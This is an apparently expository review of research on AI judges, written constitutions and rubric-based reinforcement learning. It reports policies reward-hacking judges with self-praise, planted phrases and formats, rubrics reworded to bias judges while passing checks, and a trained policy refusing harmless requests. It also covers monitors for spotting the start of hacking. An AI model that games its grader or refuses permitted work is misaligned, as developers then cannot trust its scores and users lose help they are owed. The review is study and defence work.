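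Judges can also agree because the text isn't detailed enough to make them disagree. When a user asked how to build self-defence weapons from household items, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways the user could protect themselves. The judges rated all the answers compliant. In training, a judge that had to rank those answers couldn't use compliance to separate them, so it would rank them by its other preferences.

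### When principles conflict or run out

Judges who agreed on every line of a constitution could still disagree about what to do when the lines conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use "discretion" for the latitude this leaves to whoever picks the better answer. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic project on public input into AI constitutions, and two public safety datasets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer: the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset, and PKU. GPT-4o compared each pair once per principle and reported which answer fitted that principle better, or that neither did.

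Each pair falls into one of three classes. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if none favours either. Conflict occurred in 15 to 20% of pairs. In a conflict, someone has to decide which principle takes priority, and in a case of indifference the choice depends on something the principles don't mention. Buyl and colleagues doubt that better drafting can remove both. Adding principles reduces indifference but probably increases conflict, while making principles more specific tends to reduce conflict but increase indifference.

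Human annotators chose against consensus in 28.9% of consensus pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrariness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of pairs, and GPT-4o in less than 1% of each set. But GPT-4o had also decided what each principle favoured, so its low figure mostly reflects its agreement with itself, as the researchers acknowledge. The other figures measure disagreement with GPT-4o's reading, so we can't tell from them whether the people were arbitrary or GPT-4o misread the principles.

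Where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each annotator sided with each one and turned the counts into a ranking, using the same calculation that turns preferences between answers into scores. They compared rankings by the share of pairs of principles they put in opposite order, so identical rankings score 0% and unrelated ones about 50%. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o's ranking differed from the human one by 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 37% and DeepSeek-V3's by 53%. People ranked rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty highest, while the three models tended to put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views at the top. On PKU, the models' rankings were closer to the human one, differing by 16 to 25%.

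Reward models fitted to the human choices came closer still, at 14% and 21% on the Anthropic data. The researchers then trained two small language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, against such reward models and asked them which answers they preferred. Their rankings had barely moved. Llama's distance from the human ranking went from 69% before training to 71% after, and Mistral's from 39% to 44%, all with margins of several points. This suggests a learning gap, in which the judge had the intended priorities but the policy did not pick them up, though the evidence is limited because choosing between two answers in a prompt is a different task from writing one. A policy could write in line with the reward model's priorities and still choose by its old ones.

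### One constitution, two ways to apply it

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, separate the reading of each principle from the step that combines the readings. A model looked at pairs of answers with the human choice marked and proposed principles that would explain the choices. The researchers selected 30 of these to form a constitution. For each new pair, a model then voted under each principle for one answer, the other, or "not applicable". The final verdict can come from a fixed rule, such as a majority of the 30 votes, or from a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks an answer.

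Suppose a constitution has three lines, which favour accuracy, brevity and bullet points. One answer is accurate, and the other is wrong but short and bulleted. If each line gets one vote, the wrong answer wins two to one. A language model reading the same lines may well give accuracy more weight, although the text doesn't rank the three. A rubric with weights sets these priorities in advance.

Clifford and colleagues tested this with three preference datasets and six models, on 128 to 400 held-out pairs per dataset. With the constitution held fixed, the language model and the majority vote reached the same verdict on 73.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The language model matched the human choice on 64.5% of pairs, and the majority vote did so on 60.7%. The researchers then discarded weak principles and used counterexamples to rewrite middling ones, often adding an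 "unless" clause. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and they then matched people about equally well, at 65.5% and 64.6%. The researchers infer that part of the language model's earlier lead came from criteria it had supplied itself. The rise in agreement is suggestive at best, since the margins of error are about four points either way.

The six models also applied the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both judged a principle applicable, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model judged the same pairs twice, its two verdicts matched only 80.5% of the time. Two runs of a single model therefore disagreed about 70% as often as two different models did. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0%.

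The remaining eight points may matter even if most of the disagreement is noise that averages out in training, because noisy verdicts can still contain a consistent bias. Suppose one judge prefers the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, with both otherwise choosing at random. The first agrees with itself 52% of the time and with the second 48% of the time, a gap of four points. Over thousands of comparisons, training on the first judge's verdicts would push a policy toward shorter answers, and training on the second's would push it toward longer ones.

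### From disagreement to training

All four studies show that the text of a principle does not determine how a judge reads it. They don't show which reading is wrong, since that would require knowing what the principle's author meant, and in the home-school case either verdict is defensible. Clifford and colleagues state that a disagreement doesn't make any of the methods wrong. They treat it as a sign that the constitution is incomplete, and suggest finding the labels that flip when the judge changes and having people review them closely before any training.

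The studies also don't show that a policy would exploit differences between judges' readings. The judges who disagreed about whether a spreadsheet answer shows a desire for humanity's benefit would probably each treat all the answers to that question alike, and an error common to every answer doesn't affect training. A dispute over whether a summary must explain the risks it mentions could affect training, because the policy can write some summaries that explain them and some that don't.

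Differences in strictness are also less harmful than they look. Suppose a strict judge accepts only the best of four summaries, while a lenient judge rejects only the worst. They disagree on the middle two, but neither scores a worse summary above a better one, so both would move the policy in the right direction, though at different speeds.

Disagreement rates can also understate reading drift. The judges in these studies graded answers from models that had not been trained against them, so a difference like the one over bare lists could go unnoticed. The judges' shared tendency toward broad interpretations suggests they could also share a misreading. A disagreement rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on reading drift, and I would treat it mainly as a way to find principles that deserve attention.

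### When several readings are legitimate

Some disagreement may not be a fault. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss terms that have more than one legitimate meaning. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if it means only emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a given remark qualifies. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model gives such a term a single reading, without the argument and negotiation through which people usually settle the meaning of a contested word.

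People and institutions often decide what ambiguous words mean, but the paper gives three reasons to worry more when models do it. A model is cheap and always available, so it applies its reading at enormous scale. People are more likely to take its fluent answer as final, whereas they might treat a colleague's opinion as a starting point. And an official interpretation usually has a known author and a procedure for challenging it, while a model's verdict has neither. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023 ran its catalogue through ChatGPT instead of having people review each book.

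Two of the harms the paper lists apply directly to training. In "normative smuggling", a model replaces the user's value judgment with its own and presents the result as a neutral application of the word. In "interpretive lock-in", people reuse a model's outputs, and its first reading becomes the default from then on. Fitting a reward model to one judge's verdicts is a fairly clear case of interpretive lock-in. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed about the home-school curriculum, but a policy trained against only one of them is never exposed to the other's reading.

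Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful, and they object only where the choice causes one of the harms they describe. Their argument is conceptual and rests on illustrative cases, so it doesn't estimate how often those harms occur. The concession is a large one in training, where an update needs an ordering of the answers and incompatible readings can order them differently. Pluralism also defends only some of the measured disagreement. It can defend a split between two judges over whether omission is a form of inaccuracy, because people disagree about that too, but not a judge reversing a fifth of its verdicts when it is run again, because those reversals don't reflect a consistent reading.

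### What the law offers

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tests two of the remedies courts use for vague texts on AI judges. The first constrains how judges interpret a rule without changing the rule itself. The researchers wrote 12 instructions modelled on the principles that courts use to interpret statutes, including the narrow and broad readings, and gave all five judges the same instruction. They tested this on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for five judges is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when two do.

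Judges without any instruction had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on all five rules. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The paper argues that allowing fewer interpretations can't increase entropy, which isn't true in general. If eleven interpretations lead to one verdict and a twelfth leads to the other, removing ten of the eleven leaves an even split.

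An instruction can also lead judges to agree on the wrong reading. Judges told to read "mention all the main risks" literally would all accept a bare list, while judges told to read it by its purpose would all require explanations. The two instructions might do equally well on entropy, and someone would still have to choose between them.

The second remedy rewrites the rule, as a legislature or agency might. A single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 instructions in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings for five rules, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. In another version, they trained the smaller model with GRPO, rewarding agreement and penalizing departures from the original text. On 5,000 held-out conversations, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. If one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation,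 the average would be 0.41.

Some of the agreement came from changing what the rules required. One rule had required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its replacement requires that answers not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe plainly meets the second rule but arguably fails the first. The rewrite removed the dispute by replacing a duty to oppose these things with a ban on endorsing them, and the researchers point out that these are different demands. Most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions the researchers selected. The researchers also note that consistent judgments need not match what the rulemaker intended. Since one model played all the interpreters, we don't know how much the new wordings would increase agreement between different models.

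Caputo turns to a third legal resource, the decided case. He pairs Constitutional AI with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges resolve hard cases by appealing to general principles, and case-based alignment methods with Cass Sunstein, who stresses reasoning by analogy from earlier decisions. Caputo thinks each approach needs the other. In H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, the word "vehicles" gets its content from examples, and adding more words to the rule won't cover every new machine. Cases alone are no use either, until somebody identifies which of their facts mattered.

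Caputo proposes that developers use AI to write rules together with cases that illustrate them in different ways, and have people respond to both. This is meant to teach a model which features of a case should carry over to the next one. For the hospital summary, developers would store the bare list as a decided case, with the ruling that it doesn't count as mentioning the risks because a reader couldn't act on it. Without that reason, a judge might conclude that lists or short summaries are bad, and mark down a brief list that explains each risk in half a line. He argues for the proposal from legal theory and does not test it.

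OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues consider this directly analogous to a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused to write that essay, so Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as violations. Someone could reply that the essay would have to contain false claims, whereas the business plan need not. Who is right depends on why the tobacco plan was acceptable, and two judges given the same example could supply different reasons.

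## Training against a fixed judge with a known bias

Judges' disagreements about a principle may not affect the models trained on their grades. To test whether training amplifies a judge's preference, researchers need to train a model against a judge whose preference they already know. Real judges have many biases, not all of them known, so Wang and colleagues planted one at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based Reinforcement Learning), keeps the judge fixed, so any drift comes from the policy.

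### A rubric judge and a bonus judge

Two judges, both the open model Qwen3.5-27B, grade every answer. The rubric judge applies the rubric and gives a score from 0 to 1, called the clean reward. The bonus judge only checks whether the answer has one particular feature, and adds 0.5 if it does. The policy, the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum. An answer with the feature and a clean reward of 0.6 gets 1.1 in total, while a perfect answer without the feature gets 1.

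The researchers planted four preferences: certain words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, and a rigid three-part layout. They tried each one on two datasets, for eight runs in total. VerInstruct contains instructions with explicit constraints, and HealthBench contains medical conversations written by experts. The favoured words were variations on "empower" in VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" in HealthBench. Self-praise was typically a postscript saying that the answer met the user's needs.

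### Dating the onset

Training curves are noisy, and two people could easily place the start of hacking at different steps, so Wang and colleagues defined the start with a rule. At each step they measure the average gap between the full score and the clean reward, and how many of the answers scoring 0.99 or more contain the planted pattern according to a set of text-matching rules. The onset is the first step at which both numbers, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

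The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so the gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16 to 24% of all answers. The pattern is therefore already fairly common by the time of onset. The rule doesn't require the clean reward to fall, so onset marks exploitation of the bonus rather than a loss of quality.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The last column of the table gives each model's score on a test close to its training data. This is the strict score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench's own score for the health runs.

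| Training data | Planted preference | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |
| VerInstruct | No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
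| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |

### What the bonus cost

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus improved both scores, while training with the self-praise bonus left the model well below where it had started. The HealthBench runs with planted words and tone lost most of the benefit of training but still ended slightly above the untrained model.

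The reward didn't force the policy to give up quality, since an answer could keep its rubric score and add the pattern. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain why quality fell anyway. Suppose the clean rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the answers earn the bonus. The bonus alone has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.27 if the two are independent. An answer whose clean reward is 0.1 higher then gains 0.37 standard deviations instead of 1, so the update carries much less information about quality while the pattern is spreading.

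General tests did not reliably show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an AI evaluator compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator gives higher scores to some of the same patterns. If so, a developer who checked the model with that kind of evaluator would have preferred the reward-hacked policy.

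### Why the policy finds some preferences sooner

The odds ratio in the table is the researchers' explanation for the differences in onset. It compares how often the pattern appears in successful answers (clean reward above 0.5) with how often it appears in unsuccessful ones, during the first 60 steps. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 successful answers praise themselves, and 37 of every 1,000 unsuccessful ones do. These counts are invented, but they reproduce the VerInstruct figure:

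$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{20/980}{37/963}\approx\frac{0.0204}{0.0384}\approx 0.53$$

With a ratio that low, training for real quality makes self-praise rarer, which works against the bonus. With a ratio near 1, as for the planted words, training for quality doesn't change how often the pattern appears, so nothing offsets the bonus. With a ratio above 1, the clean reward would also help spread the pattern.

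Within each dataset, the onsets fall in the order this account predicts. Three runs would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so a match in two datasets is suggestive but not strong evidence. The researchers also repeated one run from each dataset with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The larger bonus brought the onset forward, from step 133 to 70 for the HealthBench words and from 316 to 262 for the VerInstruct format. Their published numbers don't support their claim that the link between odds ratio and onset held at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, the format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79), yet its onset came 183 steps later, and the same reversal appears at 1.0. However, this comparison mixes two datasets, which may differ in other ways.

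The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a pattern is. If 200 of every 1,000 successful answers and 320 of every 1,000 unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the ratio would still be 0.53, but the policy would receive bonuses about nine times as often from the start.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) treat frequency as half of the explanation. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training. This is the number of answers per step, times the share that contain the pattern, times the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of such bad answers that it accepts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, against judges that wrongly accept some worthless answers, such as the bare words "Thought process:". The untrained policy almost never wrote such answers, so the researchers first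 fine-tuned it to produce 14 of these patterns at controlled rates.

The policy ended up exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern that took over first had the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step out of 256, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six. In two further runs, a judge accepted one kind of bluff on 90% of problems and another, a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, on 61%. The policy wrote the second kind several times as often, and it took over first in both runs. No pattern in the main runs spread rapidly with an exposure below about 1.9.

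CHERRL's bonus judge should reward its pattern nearly every time, so exposure to the bonus depends mostly on how often the policy writes the pattern unprompted. This fits the two runs without hacking. Wang and colleagues think that polite closings are too rare in answers to VerInstruct's instructions, and three-part layouts too rare in medical answers, for the policy to discover the bonus in the time it had. They expect that it would do so with longer training, but did not test this. A run without hacking may therefore only show that the policy never wrote the answers the judge overrates, and hacking could still appear if a later version of the policy starts out writing them.

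Exposure predicts only which exploit wins first. Lyu and colleagues did four runs that set a common pattern against one the judge accepted more readily, and in three of them the more readily accepted pattern later replaced the early winner. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the judge accepted few answers, so each accepted bluff stood out more from its group. If rubric training works the same way, a judge's misreading should do the most harm where the policy is weakest at the real task.

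### Why the format spread slowly

Once the policy had found one of the judge's preferences, most of the patterns spread fast. The share of HealthBench answers with the planted words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the format in VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard each pattern is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each pattern, it produced the words every time, the tone in 98.7% of 300 attempts, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. Failed attempts at the format earn no bonus, so each batch has fewer rewarded examples to learn from.

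A policy that succeeds only two times in three would plausibly pick up the format more slowly than the words, but it should still collect plenty of bonuses, and the format spread roughly thirty times more slowly. Some of that gap comes from heavier smoothing, which the researchers applied only to the format run. The three-part layout may also have broken some of the constraints in VerInstruct's instructions, which would have lowered the clean reward each time. A single hacked format run isn't enough to separate these explanations.

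The rule records an onset only once about a fifth of answers earn the bonus, so a pattern that the policy finds early but adopts slowly gets a late onset. This may be why the format's onset came later than its odds ratio would suggest.

### Finding the onset from training logs

A developer with a real judge has no clean reward to compare against, only a log of prompts, answers, rubrics and scores. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to work from such a log. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, measures how often the suspected pattern occurs at various training steps, and narrows down when it starts to become more common.

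Over the six hacked runs, the agent's estimates of the onset were on average 20 steps from the reference. Four fell inside the reference range, and the other two missed it by six steps or fewer. A simpler monitor that looked separately at 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores did not help. Reading a single answer is rarely enough, because a phrase like "feel free to ask" looks normal unless you can see that it ends nearly every answer.

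The agent was better at identifying when the answers changed than how they changed. In the HealthBench run with planted words, for instance, it reported that answers were getting longer, although it cited the "feel free" closings as evidence. The test does not measure false alarms, because every log contained a hack and the researchers did not include the two clean runs. In everyday use, a detector would mostly read logs in which answers change because the policy is improving.

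### Planting a misreading

CHERRL gives the clearest view of amplification partly because the judge preferences it tests are so simple. Each is for a feature that a text search can find and that is unrelated to what the rubric asks. The effect of misreading a principle is spread over many criteria and looks different in different answers. In the hospital example, the naming judge scores the bare list 0.70 higher than the explaining judge does because they read "mention" differently, so a bonus of 0.5 is not unreasonably large. But if the misreading affected only one of the four risks, the difference would be 0.18, smaller than any bonus the researchers tried.

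The clean reward is also only another AI judge's score. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled steps by the same rubrics and differed from the rubric judge by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reasonably close, but the average doesn't show whether the judge's errors lean in one direction, and if the rubric's wording encourages a misreading, the human graders could have made it too.

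Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, came closer to planting a misreading of a principle. They reworded general rubrics for helpfulness and harmlessness so that a judge's agreement with human choices held up on a set of answer pairs used as a check but dropped on another set. With a reworded helpfulness rubric, the agreement of the judge Qwen3-14B went from 72.8% to 73.2% on the check pairs but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on the other set. In blind comparisons, both human and AI reviewers tended to prefer the reworded rubrics to the originals.

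The researchers then used DPO to train some policies on choices the judge made under the original rubric and others on choices it made under the reworded one. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, compared their answers. The policy trained under the reworded rubric won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference. One reworded rubric favoured brevity, and the policy learned to give one-word answers even where a short explanation would have been better. Another treated not engaging as the safest course, and the policy learned to refuse harmless requests. Those refusals met the rubric's version of "harmless" but misread the principle, because they failed the people it was meant to protect.

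The check pairs gave no protection, since policies trained only on that kind of data also lost. They won 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons, even though the judge agreed with people on that data at least as often as before. Accuracy measures how often the judge errs, but not whether its errors are biased in the same direction.

Ding and colleagues changed the text, not the judge, so they widened the wording gap described earlier. They used AI models instead of people to compare the policies, including DeepSeek-V3, which had helped reword the rubrics. However, separate reward models gave similar results.

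### Whether the learned reading carries over to new prompts

A policy could learn to get high scores from a judge on its training prompts and behave normally on all others. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* on short factual questions, using policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A policy earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0.5 for saying "I don't know" and 0 for an answer the judge rejected.

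The grader's errors about single answers mostly did not affect the policy's answers to other questions. In one test, the grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily. After training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions, it accepted 35 to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

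Errors about one kind of question did carry over to new questions of that kind. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B on 750 questions, including 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had answered correctly before training. They used a strict judge's verdicts for the rest and set the verdicts on those 12 by hand, varying how many of the correct answers were rejected. They then asked Llama about other former-state capitals it had known before training. It said "I don't know" to 31% of them when none of the 12 answers had been rejected, 85% when four had been, and 97% when all 12 had been. Llama hadn't forgotten the capitals, since it still gave the right one about 95% of the time when the researchers blocked "I don't know".

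The policy also distinguished former from present-day states more sharply than the judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained against it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. This is a learning gap of the kind described earlier, in which a tendency in the judge became close to a rule in the policy. It did not show up in overall accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know".

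Preferences about the form of an answer also generalised. In all eight runs, training against a grader that rewarded length led to longer answers to new questions. The naming judge's misreading should generalise in the same way, because a policy can recognise a bare list by its shape, whatever the report is about. A judge's odd verdict on one unusual summary would probably not affect how the policy writes other summaries.

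Extending this from factual questions to written principles is still a guess. When Yue and Vance tried a similar experiment on a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in any category, so the policy had no blind spot to learn.

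## Whether a more capable judge's reading is harder to exploit

In those experiments, policies mostly exploited errors that researchers had planted in a judge or worked into its rubric. A developer might reply that a good enough judge wouldn't make such errors, or would make so few that a policy would rarely come across one.

### The argument from understanding

A large language model learns words from how people use them, and a good one can usually explain that a hospital manager who asks for "all the main risks" wants to know what could go wrong. This counts against the classic worry that a machine given a written goal will follow the letter and miss the point. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asks whether GPT-4's apparent ability to follow people's directions and respect moral limits should have made researchers at the Machine Intelligence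 Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, more optimistic. He argues that people can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a fairly reliable answer. He stresses that he isn't accusing the researchers of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values.

Training with an AI judge relies on the judge knowing what people mean by a principle. As judges get better at this, loopholes that depend on a silly reading should close, and rubric writers shouldn't have to add clarifications such as "a name alone doesn't count as a mention."

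### The argument from unusual answers

A judge can know what a principle usually means and still give wrong verdicts on unusual answers. An answer of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10<sup>1500</sup> texts, and people have written almost none of them. A judge that misgraded only one text in a trillion would misgrade 10<sup>1488</sup>. Its accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on unusual ones. Training favours any text that the policy happens to write and the judge overrates.

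Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticises plans that need a grading rule so accurate that a capable AI could safely pursue the highest grade it can get. He is 95% confident that any such rule for a real-world task will give high grades to some things unrelated to the goal behind it, because there are exponentially many things to grade, the AI searching through them may be superintelligent, and real tasks have no clear test of success. He adds that nobody has found such a rule even for simple goals, such as making diamonds or moving a strawberry onto a plate. If the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of the goal, a judge that understands the goal better will still face it. Writers on AI safety call one version of the problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which a system banned from one way of getting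 a high score finds the most similar way that the ban doesn't cover.

Turner's 95% is about an AI that cares only about its grades and searches for ways to raise them. He doesn't think that training with a grader has to produce such an AI. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, and he compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. If so, a training judge only has to be right about the answers the policy writes, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. One of the Scale AI runs below, for example, used 12,519 prompts, 16 answers to each and five passes over the data, which comes to about a million answers.

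A search of only a million answers can still be effective because each update moves the policy toward whatever scored well in the last batch. A wrongly rewarded answer also shapes the policy even if the policy has no desire for high scores. Some of Turner's critics make this point against his proposal to train an AI to care about diamonds directly. If training rewards pictures of diamonds by mistake, the AI may learn to care about pictures.

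Both sides can accept that every judge makes errors. They disagree about how many of those errors a model can learn to exploit in an ordinary training run, and about whether a better judge prevents this or only makes it harder.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores in two fields, medicine and science. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the judge. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and the other was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is much more expensive to run. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

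Before training, the researchers compared the two judges' verdicts on the policy's answers with the panel's majority verdicts. They also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

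| | GPT-4o-mini: medicine | GPT-4o-mini: science | GPT-OSS-120B: medicine | GPT-OSS-120B: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Credits that the panel rejects, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Match with human experts (macro-F1) | 76.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's errors lean toward leniency. In science, it wrongly credited a criterion more than four times as often as it wrongly refused one.

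To see how training affected these errors, the researchers measured an *exploitation rate* every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since 25 steps earlier and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. Suppose the naming judge first credits a hospital summary only for stating the recommendation. Twenty-five steps later, it also credits three risks, weighted 1.0 each, and the word limit, weighted 0.7. All three panel models reject two of the risks because the summary only names them. One panel model accepts the third, so that credit doesn't count as wrong. The exploitation rate is 2.0 / 3.7, or 54%. The recommendation is excluded because it isn't a new credit.

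With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score climbed steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The training score also stayed close to the panel's score.

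The rate measures a share of new credits, not of the whole score, so it can rise just because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong in one period and 26 of 40 in a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 65% even though the policy gained fewer wrong credits. The fact that the panel's score levelled off is better evidence that training with the weak judge had stopped producing useful improvements.

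The medical policies' results on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 graded the responses, support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. These figures imply that the untrained model scored about 0.23, so the weak judge's policy at its peak had gained roughly 70% as much as the strong judge's policy, but only a little over half as much by the end.

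The strong judge's remaining errors are harder to interpret. It matched the human experts about as well as the individual panel models did (they scored between 79.4 and 81.3), so it may have been right, and the panel too strict, on some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected. The weak judge scored only four to six points below the strong one on agreement with the experts, but its exploitation rate by the end of training was about three to four times as high. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models to different prompts, and the modest difference between the judges on those answers became much larger once a policy trained against each judge.

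### The same mistakes, less often

For each credit that the whole panel rejected, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence what the training judge had failed to enforce. They grouped the descriptions into three kinds. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, such as a claim it only implied. In the other 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by crediting an answer on the right topic when the criterion asked for a specific claim.

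GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Those proportions also barely changed between fields or during training. The stronger judge seems to have been prone to the same errors as the weaker one but to have made them less often.

These errors are hard to blame on ignorance of what the words meant. The grading prompt told both judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, but the most common single error, at 32.9%, was to credit an answer that met one part and missed another, so the judges may have known the rule and applied it carelessly. The method may partly explain why the two judges look similar. The collection includes only cases where the judge was too lenient, and GPT-5.4 had to describe each failure without mentioning its subject, so any judge's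 errors might have fallen into a few broad kinds of leniency.

A better judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even in the policies trained with the strong judge.

### Larger policies, and a warning sign in the policy itself

The study also repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to test whether a more capable policy exploits the weak judge more. The larger policies got better scores from the panel, but exploitation did not change noticeably with size in this range. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes.

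Checking a run with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities and called it the *self-internalization gap*. They had the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable the same answers were under the policy without the rubric. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, the gap for that token is log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

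In all four main runs, this gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score kept rising to the end or nearly so. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, while stopping when the training score peaked lost 0.45 to 1.81%. Even the larger losses are small, so on the panel's measure, the extra training was mostly wasted but did not ruin the policy.

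The method works because the policy could already follow the rubrics when it saw them. With the criteria in its prompt, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when graded by the panel, higher than training ever achieved without the criteria. But the signal depends on the policy's own reading. If the policy also took "mention" to mean "name", it would write bare lists when shown the rubric. The gap between its answers with and without the rubric would then close as it learned to write those lists without seeing the rubric, and a developer could mistake that for progress.

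### Judges that reason before they score

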